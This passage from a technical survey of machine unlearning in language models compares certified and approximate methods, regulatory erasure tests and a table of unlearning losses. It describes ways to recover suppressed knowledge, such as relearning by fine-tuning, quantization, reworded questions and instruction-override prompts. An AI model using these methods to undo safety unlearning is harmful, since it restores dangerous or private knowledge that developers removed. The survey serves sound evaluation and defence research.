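Suppressing only the target broke many chains, and the other four losses scored about 0.8 on Qwen, so the damage spreads to unlisted facts. Low-rank adapters, which OBLIVIATE uses, did much worse. With them, suppressing only the target on Qwen gave scores between −0.643 and 0.109, where a negative score means that the model became more confident of the supporting facts. The 100 targets are also hard cases, because Wang and colleagues chose those with the most supporting chains. With 200 targets instead of 100, the average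 score for the minimum cut on Qwen fell from 0.915 to 0.729.

This standard conflicts with using a retrained model as the reference. A model trained without the sentence "Ron and Ginny are siblings" would still read about their parents and could still infer the relation. It would satisfy the (ε, δ) definition perfectly but fail Wei and colleagues' test. A developer who wants to remove the influence of a text should leave the supporting facts alone. One who wants nobody to learn the fact from the model also has to remove some true facts about the family that were not part of the removal request.

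### What a certificate would require

A certified method comes with a proof that its output satisfies the (ε, δ) definition. One common approach bounds the distance Δ between the unlearned weights and the retrained ones, then adds random noise to hide the difference. If both models receive Gaussian noise, a standard result from differential privacy gives a sufficient size for each weight's noise when ε is below 1:

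$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is 9.7Δ. In a model with 7 billion weights, the noise vector is about 800,000 times as long as Δ, so the model remains usable only if Δ is tiny.

Bounding Δ is feasible when the training loss is convex, as it is for a linear classifier, because deleting a few examples then moves the loss's single minimum by a limited amount. A neural network's loss has no single minimum. Some older methods also correct the weights using second derivatives of the loss, and the full matrix of these has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues call such methods impractical for language models.

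Newer results relax some of these conditions. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) gets its guarantee from noisy fine-tuning on the remaining data, without assuming convexity. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) replaces the original data with a similar dataset and scales the noise to how much the two differ. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) addresses the gap between a proof on paper and the code that runs. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence* notes that certified methods typically need more than gradients from the forget set, or impose conditions on the original training.

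*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) claims exact deletion for billion-parameter language models by deterministic replay. The developer logs the original training run and later repeats the affected part without the deleted texts. This partial retraining takes a lot of compute if the texts appeared early in the run, and only developers who kept the log can do it.

None of these proofs covers a composite loss. OBLIVIATE, NPO and the distillation methods add no calibrated noise, and nobody has bounded how far their weights are from the reference. A low loss cannot provide that bound, because the loss constrains predictions in $C$, while the certificate concerns the distribution of whole models.

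### What data protection authorities ask for

Papers on unlearning, including those by Zhang and colleagues and by the OBLIVIATE group, often cite the EU's right to erasure as a motive. The law sets no technical test for a model's weights. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* states that its tests offer no formal privacy guarantees.

In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board held that an AI model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting people's data from it, or of obtaining their data through queries, must be insignificant, taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used. The Board mentions unlearning as something a developer can consider when a person reports that a model reproduces their data, but it does not endorse any approximate method as erasure.

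If authorities apply that test to an unlearned model, the relevant scores are those for extraction. A high forget quality on TOFU would be weak evidence, since the model in Cho and colleagues' example improved its score while reciting the answers. For a model with public weights, quantization is surely a means reasonably likely to be used, because people routinely run quantized models. It is less clear whether relearning counts, and that may depend on whether the attacker needs the deleted data.

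### Suppression behind an API

Much of this evidence may not matter to a developer who offers a model only through an API. Users who cannot access the weights cannot fine-tune or quantize them, so suppressing the knowledge may be enough. OBLIVIATE lends this some support, because after unlearning had caused a model to collapse generally, only further training recovered the knowledge. Jailbreaks, other prompt attacks, quantization and worked examples in the prompt all failed. But nobody would deploy a collapsed model, so this result is weak evidence about models that still work.

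The reply also assumes that prompts cannot recover the forgotten information, but DUET's student leaked some when Zhong and colleagues reworded the questions. Developers commonly quantize models to serve them at lower cost, so the failure that Zhang and colleagues measured can happen without an attacker. Customers who can fine-tune the model through an API could also make it relearn the forgotten information.

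Another defence is that relearning proves little if the attacker needs the forget set, since anyone who has the Harry Potter novels doesn't need to recover them from a model. This is convincing for copyright but weaker for dangerous knowledge, because relearning on a small sample can restore the rest.

Suppression is therefore easiest to justify when the developer controls the weights, tests the quantized version that users will query, and wants the model to refuse rather than lack the knowledge. It is hardest to justify for open-weight models and for privacy requests, where a noticeable gap in the model's answers can itself identify the person.

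### The losses side by side

In the table below, "floor" means the loss has a lowest possible value. The last two columns list results from tests described in this and earlier sections, and a method may have other, untested strengths and weaknesses.

| Method | Terms | Source of facts | Floor | Did well on | Fell short on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues' 2023 loss | Ascent, random answers, KL | Original model | No | Harmful prompts it had not seen | Varied text in larger models |
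| NPO + retain loss | Bounded suppression, ordinary training | Retain texts | Yes | TOFU with half the data to forget | 4-bit rounding |
| SIU | Training on a false name, masked KL | Developer's sentences, original model | Yes | New images of the target | Recognising a relative in the same photograph |
| OBLIVIATE | Masked loss, squared error, cross-entropy | Original model on WikiText | Yes | WMDP, 4-bit rounding | Matching the reference's perplexity, small forget sets, relearning |
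| NEDS | Bounded suppression, training on neighbours | Wikidata, ConceptNet | Yes | Direct and multi-hop questions | Inverse questions on Mistral |
| Hallucination-guided unlearning | Ascent on marked tokens, KL, gate penalty | Trusted corpus, used to mark tokens | Only through its gates | Economics questions | Removing true statements |
| ReVa | Squared distance to a refusal pattern | None | Yes | Repeated refusals | Choosing "I don't know" as an option |
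| DUET | Huber loss on the teacher's top logits | Original model under an instruction | Yes | Prompts to ignore instructions | Reworded questions |
| SHIFT | KL to an extrapolated teacher, KL to the original | Retain texts, original model | Yes | Closeness to the TOFU reference | Questions on forgotten news |
| UNDO | Any unlearning loss, then KL after damage | Suppressed model | Yes, in the KL step | Relearning in small models | General ability of Gemma-2-2B |
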